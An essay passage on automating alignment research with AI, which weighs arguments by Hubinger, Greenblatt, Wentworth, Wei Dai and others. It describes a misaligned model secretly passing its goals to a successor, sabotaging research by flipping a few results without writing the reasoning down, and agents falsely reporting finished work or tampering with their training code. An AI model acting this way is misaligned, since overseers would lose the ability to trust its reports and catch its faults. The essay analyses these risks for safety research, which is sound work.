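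Carlsmith's reply also depends on AI systems staying near the human level long enough to be useful. A commenter on *The Problem* argued that if AI systems about as good as people at all remote jobs exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the later systems will arrive in a crucially different world. Someone defending the essay agreed with most of the commenter's major points and agreed that research on using untrusted AI safely was important. A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought the intermediate stage might never come. People built AlphaZero, which is superhuman at board games, without help from expert-level automated researchers, and this reader's main guess was that they would build a superintelligence just as directly. There would then be no early automated researchers to make trustworthy. This is less likely now that agents can do nearly all the engineering in a research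 project, though a new kind of AI could still overtake them.

Yudkowsky makes one exception to his doubts about checking an AI's work. He calls interpretability "a kind of work where you can actually see the results", so people might be able to accept interpretability research from an AI. But he doubts that this research would save them. If a company discovered that its AI was planning to kill everyone, it still wouldn't know how to build a powerful AI without such a plan, and if it stopped, a competitor might go ahead.

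Carlsmith's fallback argument is that automated research could be useful even if it never solves alignment. AI systems below the level of top experts might produce evidence that the problem is too hard for the plan to work, for instance by showing that every known way of removing deception from a model only hides it. Carlsmith hopes that such evidence would help motivate people to hold back. Yudkowsky's example suggests that this helps little if only one company acts on the evidence. Pessimists should therefore give the work some credit that the model leaves out if they think governments would respond to clear evidence, but not if they expect governments to ignore it.

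### A client who cannot tell when the expert is wrong

An AI could be safe and brilliant and still be useless to people who don't know what to ask it. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment will, like that client, not know what they need, which questions to ask, or which of their requests make sense.

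He considers the sketch too optimistic because the client has hired a competent, honest expert. A client who knows little is just as likely to hire someone equally clueless or someone happy to hide problems. Developers face a similar choice when they decide which behaviour to reward in an AI. If they can't tell expert writing about alignment from a good imitation, they can't reliably train an AI to produce expert writing.

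In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. The model writes whatever would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal states and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss therefore trusts the answer, and nobody notices that it isn't a prediction about the plan. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment to see this mistake immediately. Developers now train models much more heavily to answer questions, so the example is dated, but he always expected the real mistakes to be subtler.

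If the people in charge never notice a failure, they can't learn from it. Wentworth therefore thinks that making the AI more expert or less deceptive does little about the main obstacle, their own ignorance. He thinks better-designed software could probably help a lot in principle, since it can prevent many of the mistakes that people blame on users. In his example, pilots kept retracting their landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one beside it, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent, and someone designing software for AI-run alignment research would need to know which alignment mistakes to prevent.

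He advises anyone who hopes to hand over alignment research to AI to become more expert in it first. He means expertise in aligning AI significantly smarter than people, not in "hacky tricks" that most people expect to fail as AI improves. He thinks people can usefully prepare for automated research, but mainly by working on the core problem, because that teaches them what to ask for.

A comment under his later postmortem of the alignment field applied a similar judgement to particular kinds of work. Another participant had suggested four that seemed promising:

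- building models with deliberate flaws, to find out how little it takes to produce deception
- studying why neural networks sometimes generalise well and sometimes don't
- making reward models that stay accurate when developers train against them very hard
- scalable oversight

The comment called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, even indirectly through automated researchers. But Greenblatt and Stastny particularly want more research on how training generalises.

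The commenter allowed some exceptions. Different versions of the four might help, though nobody seemed to be working on them. One mathematical approach to generalisation was going in a useful direction, mostly because it could help with interpretability, which both participants thought might be on track. Demonstrations of alarming behaviour could also be useful as political propaganda. Other readers asked for the reasoning behind the verdict. One couldn't see how scalable oversight could be useless to people who hand research over to AI, since they would need some kind of oversight and would want to know how each kind fails.

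Another objection to Wentworth's argument is that it proves too much, since office workers regularly do work their employers couldn't do, and the employers can often check it. A reviewer of his post agreed that an ignorant client can be fooled but thought he had neglected a point Leike also makes, that ideas are easier to judge than to invent.

The reviewer was not fully convinced, because developers could train an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible but would have trouble testing whether it did so on alignment research. A reckless company might also ask its own AI for advice and then follow a reckless plan. The reviewer expected some benefit only if developers moved one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal, and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

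Wentworth himself gives a reason to doubt that this work deserves no credit. He thinks a client who understands a bit more will usually get somewhat better results, even if she still understands much too little. If so, an experiment that shows safety researchers which mistakes they tend to miss in AI-written papers should help somewhat too, even if it uses present models. His argument supports giving little credit to work that only improves the AI, and more to work that also teaches the people who will direct it.

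### A model that aligns its successor to itself

Evan Hubinger thinks using AI systems for alignment research is a very good plan, but he fears that a misaligned model would sabotage it. In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he agreed with a critic that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world, but it might not have to. People will very likely use the model to help design its successor, and it could secretly pass on its own goals instead of the ones people intended, then leave the takeover to a more capable descendant. By then, people might have given its descendants a great deal of power in the economy, and one that revealed its misalignment could induce others to do the same.

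The saboteur would have to be better at hiding than present models are, and Hubinger gives a reason to expect that future models will be. He thinks of a model as able to play many characters learned from text. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence and gets little reward for it, so training instead favours characters drawn from fiction about AI, which misbehave in obvious ways, such as blackmail. As models improve, training will increasingly favour characters based on the model's prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave. Some of these could be misaligned and much better at concealing it. In early 2024 he gave a 10–15% chance that training would catastrophically select a misaligned character.

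The critic replied that no superintelligence has written any of the text that models learn from, so misaligned characters would probably stay near the human level and behave badly in ways that people could verify. Hubinger agreed that it would take a lot of training to produce a literal imitation of a superintelligence. But he expects companies to do a lot of training, and thinks more capable characters will be harder to deal with even if they fall short of superintelligence.

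They also disagreed about whether people would notice the sabotage. The critic expected it to show in the model's written reasoning or internal states. Hubinger was excited about examining internal states but sceptical that written reasoning would help much, because a model could spoil research by reversing the sign of a few results, which takes so little thought that it might never need to write it down. Another commenter answered that a model that has to keep all its sabotage out of its written reasoning can do far less damage, and that people should be very happy about that.

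Even imperfect detection makes a large difference over several generations. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of being misaligned at first. If people catch and repair 80% of these cases, a chain of ten generations has about a 90% chance of staying aligned. If misaligned models hide so well that people catch only 20%, the chance falls to about 66%. These figures are illustrative and assume the risk is the same in every generation.

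### Does the gap between generations grow?

The critic was more hopeful about the chain. Agent N+1 is less capable than the finished agent N for most of its training, so people could use agent N to help give agent N+1 good values early on, and then preserve those values as it improved. The critic compared this to proof by induction, in which mathematicians prove a first case and then show that each case leads to the next. The critic's first case was Claude 3 Opus, a well-behaved model from 2024.

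Hubinger called this the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. But he described progress in AI as "a smooth exponential", which would mean that the gap between each model and the next keeps growing. Checking the next model would then get harder with every generation. He also said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people reviewing what models do to catch alignment problems.

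A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, asked what units he was using. The frontier score on that index has risen in roughly a straight line over time, even though the scores are calculated without using release dates. The commenter had the impression that ratings based on people's votes between pairs of chatbots had also risen fairly steadily, with smaller gains per model because companies had begun to release models more often.

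METR's measurements seem to support Hubinger more, because the length of task that models can do keeps doubling. The commenter argued that even this could mean a constant gap between each model and its predecessor. Suppose an old model completes half of all one-hour tasks and a new model completes half of all two-hour tasks. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour parts, the old model has a 50% chance of completing each part and a 25% chance of completing both. After the next doubling, the newest model would have the same 50% to 25% advantage over its predecessor.

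Hubinger answered that people can't always split a task this way, and that overseeing a smarter system may be a task they can't split. He also pointed out that AI revenue has grown exponentially, which may reflect exponential growth in the work AI can do. He admitted that it is tricky to translate any of these measures into the difficulty of oversight.

The commenter seems to be right that common measures of capability don't show a growing gap, but that doesn't show that oversight will stay equally hard. Whether the chain holds depends on how often agent N and its human colleagues miss a serious fault in agent N+1, and none of these measures track that. If the miss rate is 1% in every generation, a chain of six generations has about a 94% chance of holding. If the rate starts at 1% and doubles each generation, the chance is about 49%.

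Researchers could start to estimate this rate by planting faults in models and asking each model's predecessor to find them. If predecessors did worse with each generation, that would support Hubinger's worry. The results wouldn't be conclusive, since a model might hide its own faults better than researchers can hide planted ones, but even someone who expects the chain to break has a reason to want the experiment done.

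### Expecting a harder problem and still recommending present work

Hubinger does not think people can leave the hard parts of alignment to AI. He expects human researchers will still have to do much of the work when those parts appear, and that a race between companies might leave too little time to automate everything at the end. He also argues, much as Wentworth does, that people who have never worked on the hard parts won't know what they are building the AI researcher to do, or be able to test it properly or give it useful feedback.

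Despite this, he mostly recommends research on present systems. He begins with interpretability because overseeing models' behaviour should get harder as they improve, while overseeing their thoughts might not. A better model can be better at behaving well during a test, but it isn't clearly any better at not thinking about being tested.

Hubinger wants researchers to build more models with deliberate flaws because they can check whether they have fixed a flaw they put there. Next, he would like them to reproduce the faults that long training on real-world tasks might cause, before those faults appear by accident. He also thinks such models are critical for convincing the rest of the world that the hard problems are real. The comment under Wentworth's postmortem allowed a similar political use, but Hubinger expects technical lessons as well.

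These models are also part of Hubinger's answer to the problem of the first dangerous try. He thinks developers will eventually have to train an AI without being able to check whether it came out aligned. He calls getting this right "one-shotting alignment". Their best evidence would come from first testing the training process on models whose faults they could check. They would also need to predict how training generalises, and to have oversight that works without correct human answers to compare against.

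Hubinger also proposes teaching a model in detail what a well-aligned AI is like before rewarding it for behaving like one. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents describing a type of AI with several bad habits. When they then trained it to show some of those habits, it picked up the others without further training. He hopes good traits will work the same way, so that developers can train the traits they find easiest to check and the model will pick up the rest. He would also train models to report their intentions honestly, since their written reasoning may not always reveal those intentions.

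As a second line of defence, he recommends research on making sabotage as difficult as possible, which could let people get useful alignment research out of a fairly misaligned model for longer. This work includes testing models on records of real research inside AI companies, where they should be less able to recognise a test. He also wants to speed up the automation of alignment research, as long as it targets the hard problems.

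Hubinger and the commenter both expect methods that work on easy cases to be inadequate later, but Hubinger's list includes three of the four kinds of work the commenter called useless. They disagree about whether those methods can help people and early automated researchers find better ones. How hard alignment is and whether a handoff can work are therefore separate questions. Hubinger and Greenblatt think the problem may be very hard but still see a way for automated researchers to help. Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth are pessimistic about both. The critic in Hubinger's discussion was optimistic about both, and told everyone outside Anthropic to work on something else because the chain was already on track.

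### What they would do instead

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if only the most powerful companies and countries held back, less powerful ones would eventually catch up as computers and algorithms improved. Holding back would therefore only postpone the danger unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He thought that human science could solve alignment in a hundred years if people had unlimited retries. A halt could give them that time, but their first mistake with a dangerous system could still kill everyone.

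Some pessimists would rather spend the time on research done by humans. A critic of Clymer's plan for truth-seeking AI researchers thought that people could learn now how to properly build a limited AI for particular tasks, and was baffled that so much of the field had given up trying. The critic expected "pure chaos", both political and scientific, if early general AI systems were running alignment experiments.

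Others would improve the researchers. One possibility is whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a person's brain. Carlsmith sees the attraction, because an emulated researcher might have human values by default, while an AI has to learn them. Yudkowsky has suggested using AI to look for genetic clues to making adults more intelligent, since the AI would then mainly have to understand biology. Even so, he thought people who tried this would probably die. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement, but worries that it would require too long a pause. He adds that anyone who thinks AIs as good at research as top human experts couldn't solve alignment has to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

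These alternatives may all be unavailable. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on a long global pause or on enhanced researchers. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commenter described trying to persuade potential donors to fund AI safety. The donors thought this meant stopping AI development, which they were sure would never happen, and they were annoyed to hear an idea they considered dumb. The commenter also expects AI systems to massively accelerate AI research, which would leave people less time to arrange a halt. One conversation is weak evidence about what governments would do, especially after a frightening accident.

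The lack of an alternative doesn't make a handoff more likely to work. If trustworthy automated researchers have no chance of solving alignment, preparing for them is pointless even if a halt is impossible. But this argument works only if the chance is almost exactly zero. Suppose a pessimist thinks that a long halt has a 10% chance of happening and would prevent a catastrophe, and that without one, automated researchers have a 2% chance of solving alignment. Raising the chance of a halt to 12% would improve the overall chance of survival by about two percentage points. Doubling the automated researchers' chance to 4% would improve it by 1.8 points. Which she should work on depends on which is easier to achieve.

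She can also support both. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay shared Griffin's worry that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and argued that beyond some point only laws or social pressure to slow capabilities research could reduce this risk. Carlsmith basically agreed. He wants people to try extremely hard to automate alignment research, and thinks holding back AI development would remain extremely important even if they succeeded.

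## Would the work be done anyway, and can it do harm?

A company that sells a coding agent loses customers when the agent claims to have finished work it skipped, and loses time when the agent does this to the company's own researchers. Companies therefore have a financial reason to do some of the groundwork for automated alignment research themselves. Abram Demski noted in *Anti-slop interventions?* that if the main danger is output that looks good but is wrong, people working on capabilities and people working on alignment want some of the same fixes. A pessimist should give safety researchers little credit for fixes that companies would have made without them, and should worry that the other fixes might speed up AI development.

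### Fixes that companies would pay for

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects companies to improve fairly quickly on the faults easiest to notice and measure. Overselling hinders AI research as well as paid products, so companies will have to solve much of the problem by the time AI systems do all of that research. He describes four ways they might solve it, which would have very different effects on safety research that is hard to check.

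One way is to collect good training data for the tasks that matter most to capabilities research and are reasonably easy to verify. An agent might learn to report a training run honestly because the company can repeat the run to check. Greenblatt thinks this might not help much with safety research that is hard to check, especially work unlike ordinary machine learning. A company could also organise its research around numbers that are easy to check, and train AI systems to be extremely good at raising them. That could be enough to automate AI research even if the systems were bad at the parts that are harder to check, but it would not help with the harder safety work at all.

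Developing scalable oversight for tasks on which people mostly agree would be more useful. It would help with some safety research, but Greenblatt thinks it would not come close to making a handoff safe. It would be most useful to find general methods that carry good behaviour over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. Greenblatt is hopeful about such methods unless the AI systems are scheming, which the methods would do very little to prevent by default.

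Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies are trying very hard to make their AI systems good at AI research, where work is fairly easy to verify and the systems can improve a score step by step. This suggests that the two least helpful routes will be the most convenient for companies. They could end up with AI systems that greatly speed up their research but can't be relied on to align a successor.

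Companies could also fix the visible faults in a way that makes later systems more dangerous. Alex Mallen, who wrote most of an appendix to Greenblatt's post, thinks companies may train models on their customers' real work because that addresses customers' complaints directly. A model trained this way might earn reward for results that hold up over a long time, including results it reached through shortcuts that nobody discovers. It could learn to pursue apparent success over longer periods and by more ambitious means, such as tampering with the code that trains it. A researcher who finds a safer fix before companies adopt this one deserves credit, even though they would have dealt with the complaints without her.

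### Where a safety researcher adds most

Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives might help a lot but won't solve the problem. A handoff needs AI systems that can work alone on very confusing questions, such as how to align a vastly superhuman AI, and companies have no strong commercial reason to train for that. He advises safety-minded researchers to concentrate on cases that are very hard to check, try to make AI systems useful for conceptual research, and leave everyday lapses in software engineering to the companies.

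He admits it is tricky to choose work that capabilities staff would not do later anyway, or that is much more useful if done sooner. Some of this work would also mainly make AI companies more successful, which he thinks is bad because it speeds up AI progress.

He therefore finds it promising to press companies to move some effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy. He thinks this is better than working on the faults directly, unless the direct work is carefully chosen. One possible reason is that the move leaves fewer people working on capabilities. Suppose a company has 100 engineers doing that work. If it moves ten of them to develop a fix, 90 remain. If outside researchers supply the same fix, all 100 continue working on capabilities, with a better tool.

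Companies already do some work on conceptual reasoning. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has published a Conceptual Reasoning Index, which tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. An AI generated close to 14,000 of these checks, and the index uses the 567 that researchers reviewed and approved. The same post describes 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, including how an agent should deal with near copies of itself. A model can be consistent and wrong, so high scores on the index would not show that it has good research judgement. But if a safety researcher is planning a similar test, someone else might build one anyway.

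### Did earlier safety research speed up AI?

The best-known example of safety research that may have sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers the second predicts people will like. The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* points out that researchers proposed the method in 2017 and that five years later it was crucial in making language models useful.

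Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defends that work and says he isn't persuaded that it did more harm than good, though he doesn't think all RLHF research is worthwhile. He argues that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* found this claim confusing so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from GPT-3 in little except RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities about as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Another commenter thought someone else would probably have used RLHF anyway, and that John Schulman,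 whose team had built ChatGPT, would obviously have used it or something equally good. If people had never adopted RLHF, this commenter thought, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway is a good defence against the charge of harm, but it also reduces the credit. If another team would have developed RLHF a year later, the early researchers brought forward both the commercial race and any safety benefits by a year. ChatGPT's success doesn't show how large either effect was, because nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF.

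*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues more directly against groundwork. Research is hard to evaluate, and an AI researcher can exploit flaws in the evaluation. Solving this problem makes automated researchers usable, and they will then speed up AI progress further. If nobody solves it, the post predicts that people will fairly easily catch the first AI researchers cheating and dismiss them as useless. Society would then have more time to prepare, which the post considers a good outcome.

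That outcome depends on companies giving up on the AI researchers or waiting until they can fix them. Greenblatt points out that sloppy AI systems have to be more capable to help as much as careful ones. A company could respond by training more capable systems, but the chance of scheming grows mostly with general capability. Sloppy agents can also be very useful for research whose results can be scored reliably, so leaving them sloppy might hold back safety research while capabilities research continued.

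The post suggests continuing safety research by building tests of traits such as honesty and stable goals, which automated researchers could later use as a target. If those researchers eventually repeat a year of current progress in a day, today's training methods may matter little. Good tests might stay useful longer, because designing them takes deep thought that may be hard to automate. But the tests would have to withstand automated researchers trying very hard to raise the score, and people can only include temptations they can think of. According to the post, people will therefore keep renewing the tests with help from AI systems they trust.

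### Whether safety research gains more

Faster AI progress does less damage if safety research speeds up even more. Suppose a handoff is 24 months away at the present pace, and a fix makes capabilities research 10% faster and safety research 30% faster. The handoff comes in just under 22 months, but by then safety researchers have done about 28 months' worth of work at the old pace. If both kinds of research go 20% faster, the handoff comes in 20 months and safety researchers have done 24 months' worth, the same as without the fix. If capabilities research goes 30% faster and safety research only 10% faster, safety researchers have done about 20 months' worth by the handoff.

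Governments don't work faster in any of these cases, so someone who hopes mainly for regulation or a long pause loses time even if safety research gains the most.

Greenblatt thinks that overselling by models currently hurts safety research only modestly more than capabilities research. He expects the gap to grow once companies have fixed the faults that cost them money. He also thinks that models barely seem to try on conceptual and written work, and that this already causes a clearly larger gap. This fits the view in the Redwood Research post on deference that safety work gains more than capabilities work from extra thinking.

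*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that models are bad at alignment research partly because they are poor at philosophy and at reasoning about questions without known answers. It argues that similar weaknesses make them bad at AI research, so fixing these weaknesses could speed up both. It adds that some philosophical skills might help alignment more.

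Both sides rely on judgement rather than direct evidence. The nearest evidence is that agents have beaten human researchers on alignment problems where results could be scored, while experts rejected the papers agents wrote on open-ended questions. This suggests that better judgement in agents would be especially valuable for safety research, but it doesn't show how much a particular fix would help each kind of work. Researchers could measure that by comparing a model with and without the fix on both kinds of task.

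### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Groundwork could also do harm by making it look safe to hand alignment research over to an AI when it isn't. Suppose an AI that does research often claims to have run experiments that it skipped. Its developers know they can't trust it. Training it to report accurately would remove their most obvious reason to delay the handoff, even if the AI still couldn't tell whether an experiment's results apply to its successor.

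Wei Dai makes a general version of this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until someone solves it. They may well allow a release while an illegible problem remains. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. He concludes that working on highly legible problems has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe and may do harm.

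Safety work can do harm if it brings forward the release of a system with a hidden fault. Suppose leaders will release a system once researchers have fixed its visible faults, which will take four years, and other researchers have a 20% chance each year of finding a hidden fault that would be catastrophic. They then have a 59% chance of finding it before the release. If extra work fixes the visible faults in three years, that chance falls to 49%. But if leaders would release the system after three years whether or not anyone had fixed the visible faults, the extra work would not reduce the time for finding the hidden one.

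Many of Wei Dai's readers doubted that leaders would wait. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a scandal in which the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety problem. A third argued that many important visible problems don't slow development at all. Anthropic, for example, would be extremely unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre document describing its intended character. Wei Dai replied to one such objection that his argument still applies to whichever problems would hold up a release.

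OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the safeguards the company added before release, including training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

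Companies react differently, though. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI confirmed a pause, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The Astra case supports Wei Dai's assumption that a visible problem can delay a release and that work on it can help end the delay. It doesn't show that OpenAI left a hidden problem unsolved, and the visible danger was hacking rather than bad alignment research.

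Wei Dai also considers a reply he attributes to Christiano, that people may need to solve some visible problems before they can solve the hidden ones. For example, they might have to learn to align present models before they could find methods that work on much more capable ones. Wei Dai would question how strong that dependence is, and whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

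His argument does not count against all groundwork. He thinks that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders then have a reason to wait. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he says that the philosophical competence of AI systems is still largely illegible and therefore neglected. He doubts that people can make all the hidden problems clear to everyone who matters, but he sees some hope in explaining them to future AI advisers. Those advisers would need good judgement, so by his reasoning a test that exposed poor judgement in AI researchers would be one of the safer kinds of present work.

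### The cost of leaving the faults alone

Greenblatt's main reply to worries about harm is that companies might fail to fix these faults even when it would be profitable, and that a handoff would very likely be catastrophic if nobody ever fixed them. This judgement depends on a handoff going ahead despite the faults. A pessimist who thinks visible sloppiness would lead companies to wait has less reason to want it fixed.

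He also worries that people will leave the problem to the last minute. They need time to fix it and more time to learn whether the fix works well enough for a handoff. A fix also needs testing on more than one model, as OpenAI's reported trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. Researchers who start early can see whether a method keeps working from one model to the next. Starting early helps less if later AI systems are so different that earlier results no longer apply.

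One commenter on Wei Dai's post thought safety work was most valuable just before AI systems become dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems and test solutions on them. That view supports preparing the tests now, but also suggests that some fixes to present models will be wasted.

### Two projects compared

Suppose two teams ask a funder for the same amount of money. The first wants to stop coding agents from falsely claiming to have finished their work, by training them to compare their final report with the original instructions and the changes they made. The second wants to test an AI's judgement in conceptual research. It would give the AI an unpublished question, such as whether a particular honesty test would still work on a more capable model, and ask experts to grade its reasoning.

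The coding team's project is easier to complete, and its methods could help AI researchers report experiments honestly. But companies already want this fix, and Greenblatt's 70% forecast suggests they may well make it soon. Success would also immediately make coding agents more valuable, which could bring in more money for developing capable AI. The judgement team's tests would have fewer paying customers, but they might still speed up AI research if developers trained on them, since that research needs judgement too.

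The figures below use the earlier credit model to show how much these differences matter. They are again illustrative and in the same unit, and they leave out direct value. They use the moderate pessimist's views on the handoff and assume that both projects would do equally well at making AI researchers trustworthy, which is generous to the coding team. The last row multiplies both the benefit and the harm by the share of the work that nobody else would have done in time, because other people's work would also have caused some of the same harm.

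| | Fewer false claims in coding | Tests of conceptual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if nobody else would do it | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Harm if nobody else would do it | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Share that nobody else would do in time | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Net groundwork credit | 0.003 | 0.080 |

The judgement project gets more than twenty times as much credit as the coding project, mostly because less of its work would be done anyway. If the coding project did no harm at all, its credit would rise only to 0.013. If other companies followed Anthropic in testing conceptual reasoning, and the share of the judgement project's work that wouldn't be done otherwise fell to 0.2, its credit would still be 0.023.

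By the same calculation, the judgement team has to be more careful. If the coding project did twice the harm listed in the table, its credit would be only about −0.007, because companies would have caused most of that harm anyway. If the judgement project did harm of 0.2, its credit would be −0.046. That much harm could result if developers trained a model until it passed the tests and then took the result as proof that it was ready for a handoff. The team could reduce that risk by keeping some questions secret and publishing the kinds of bad judgement its tests miss.
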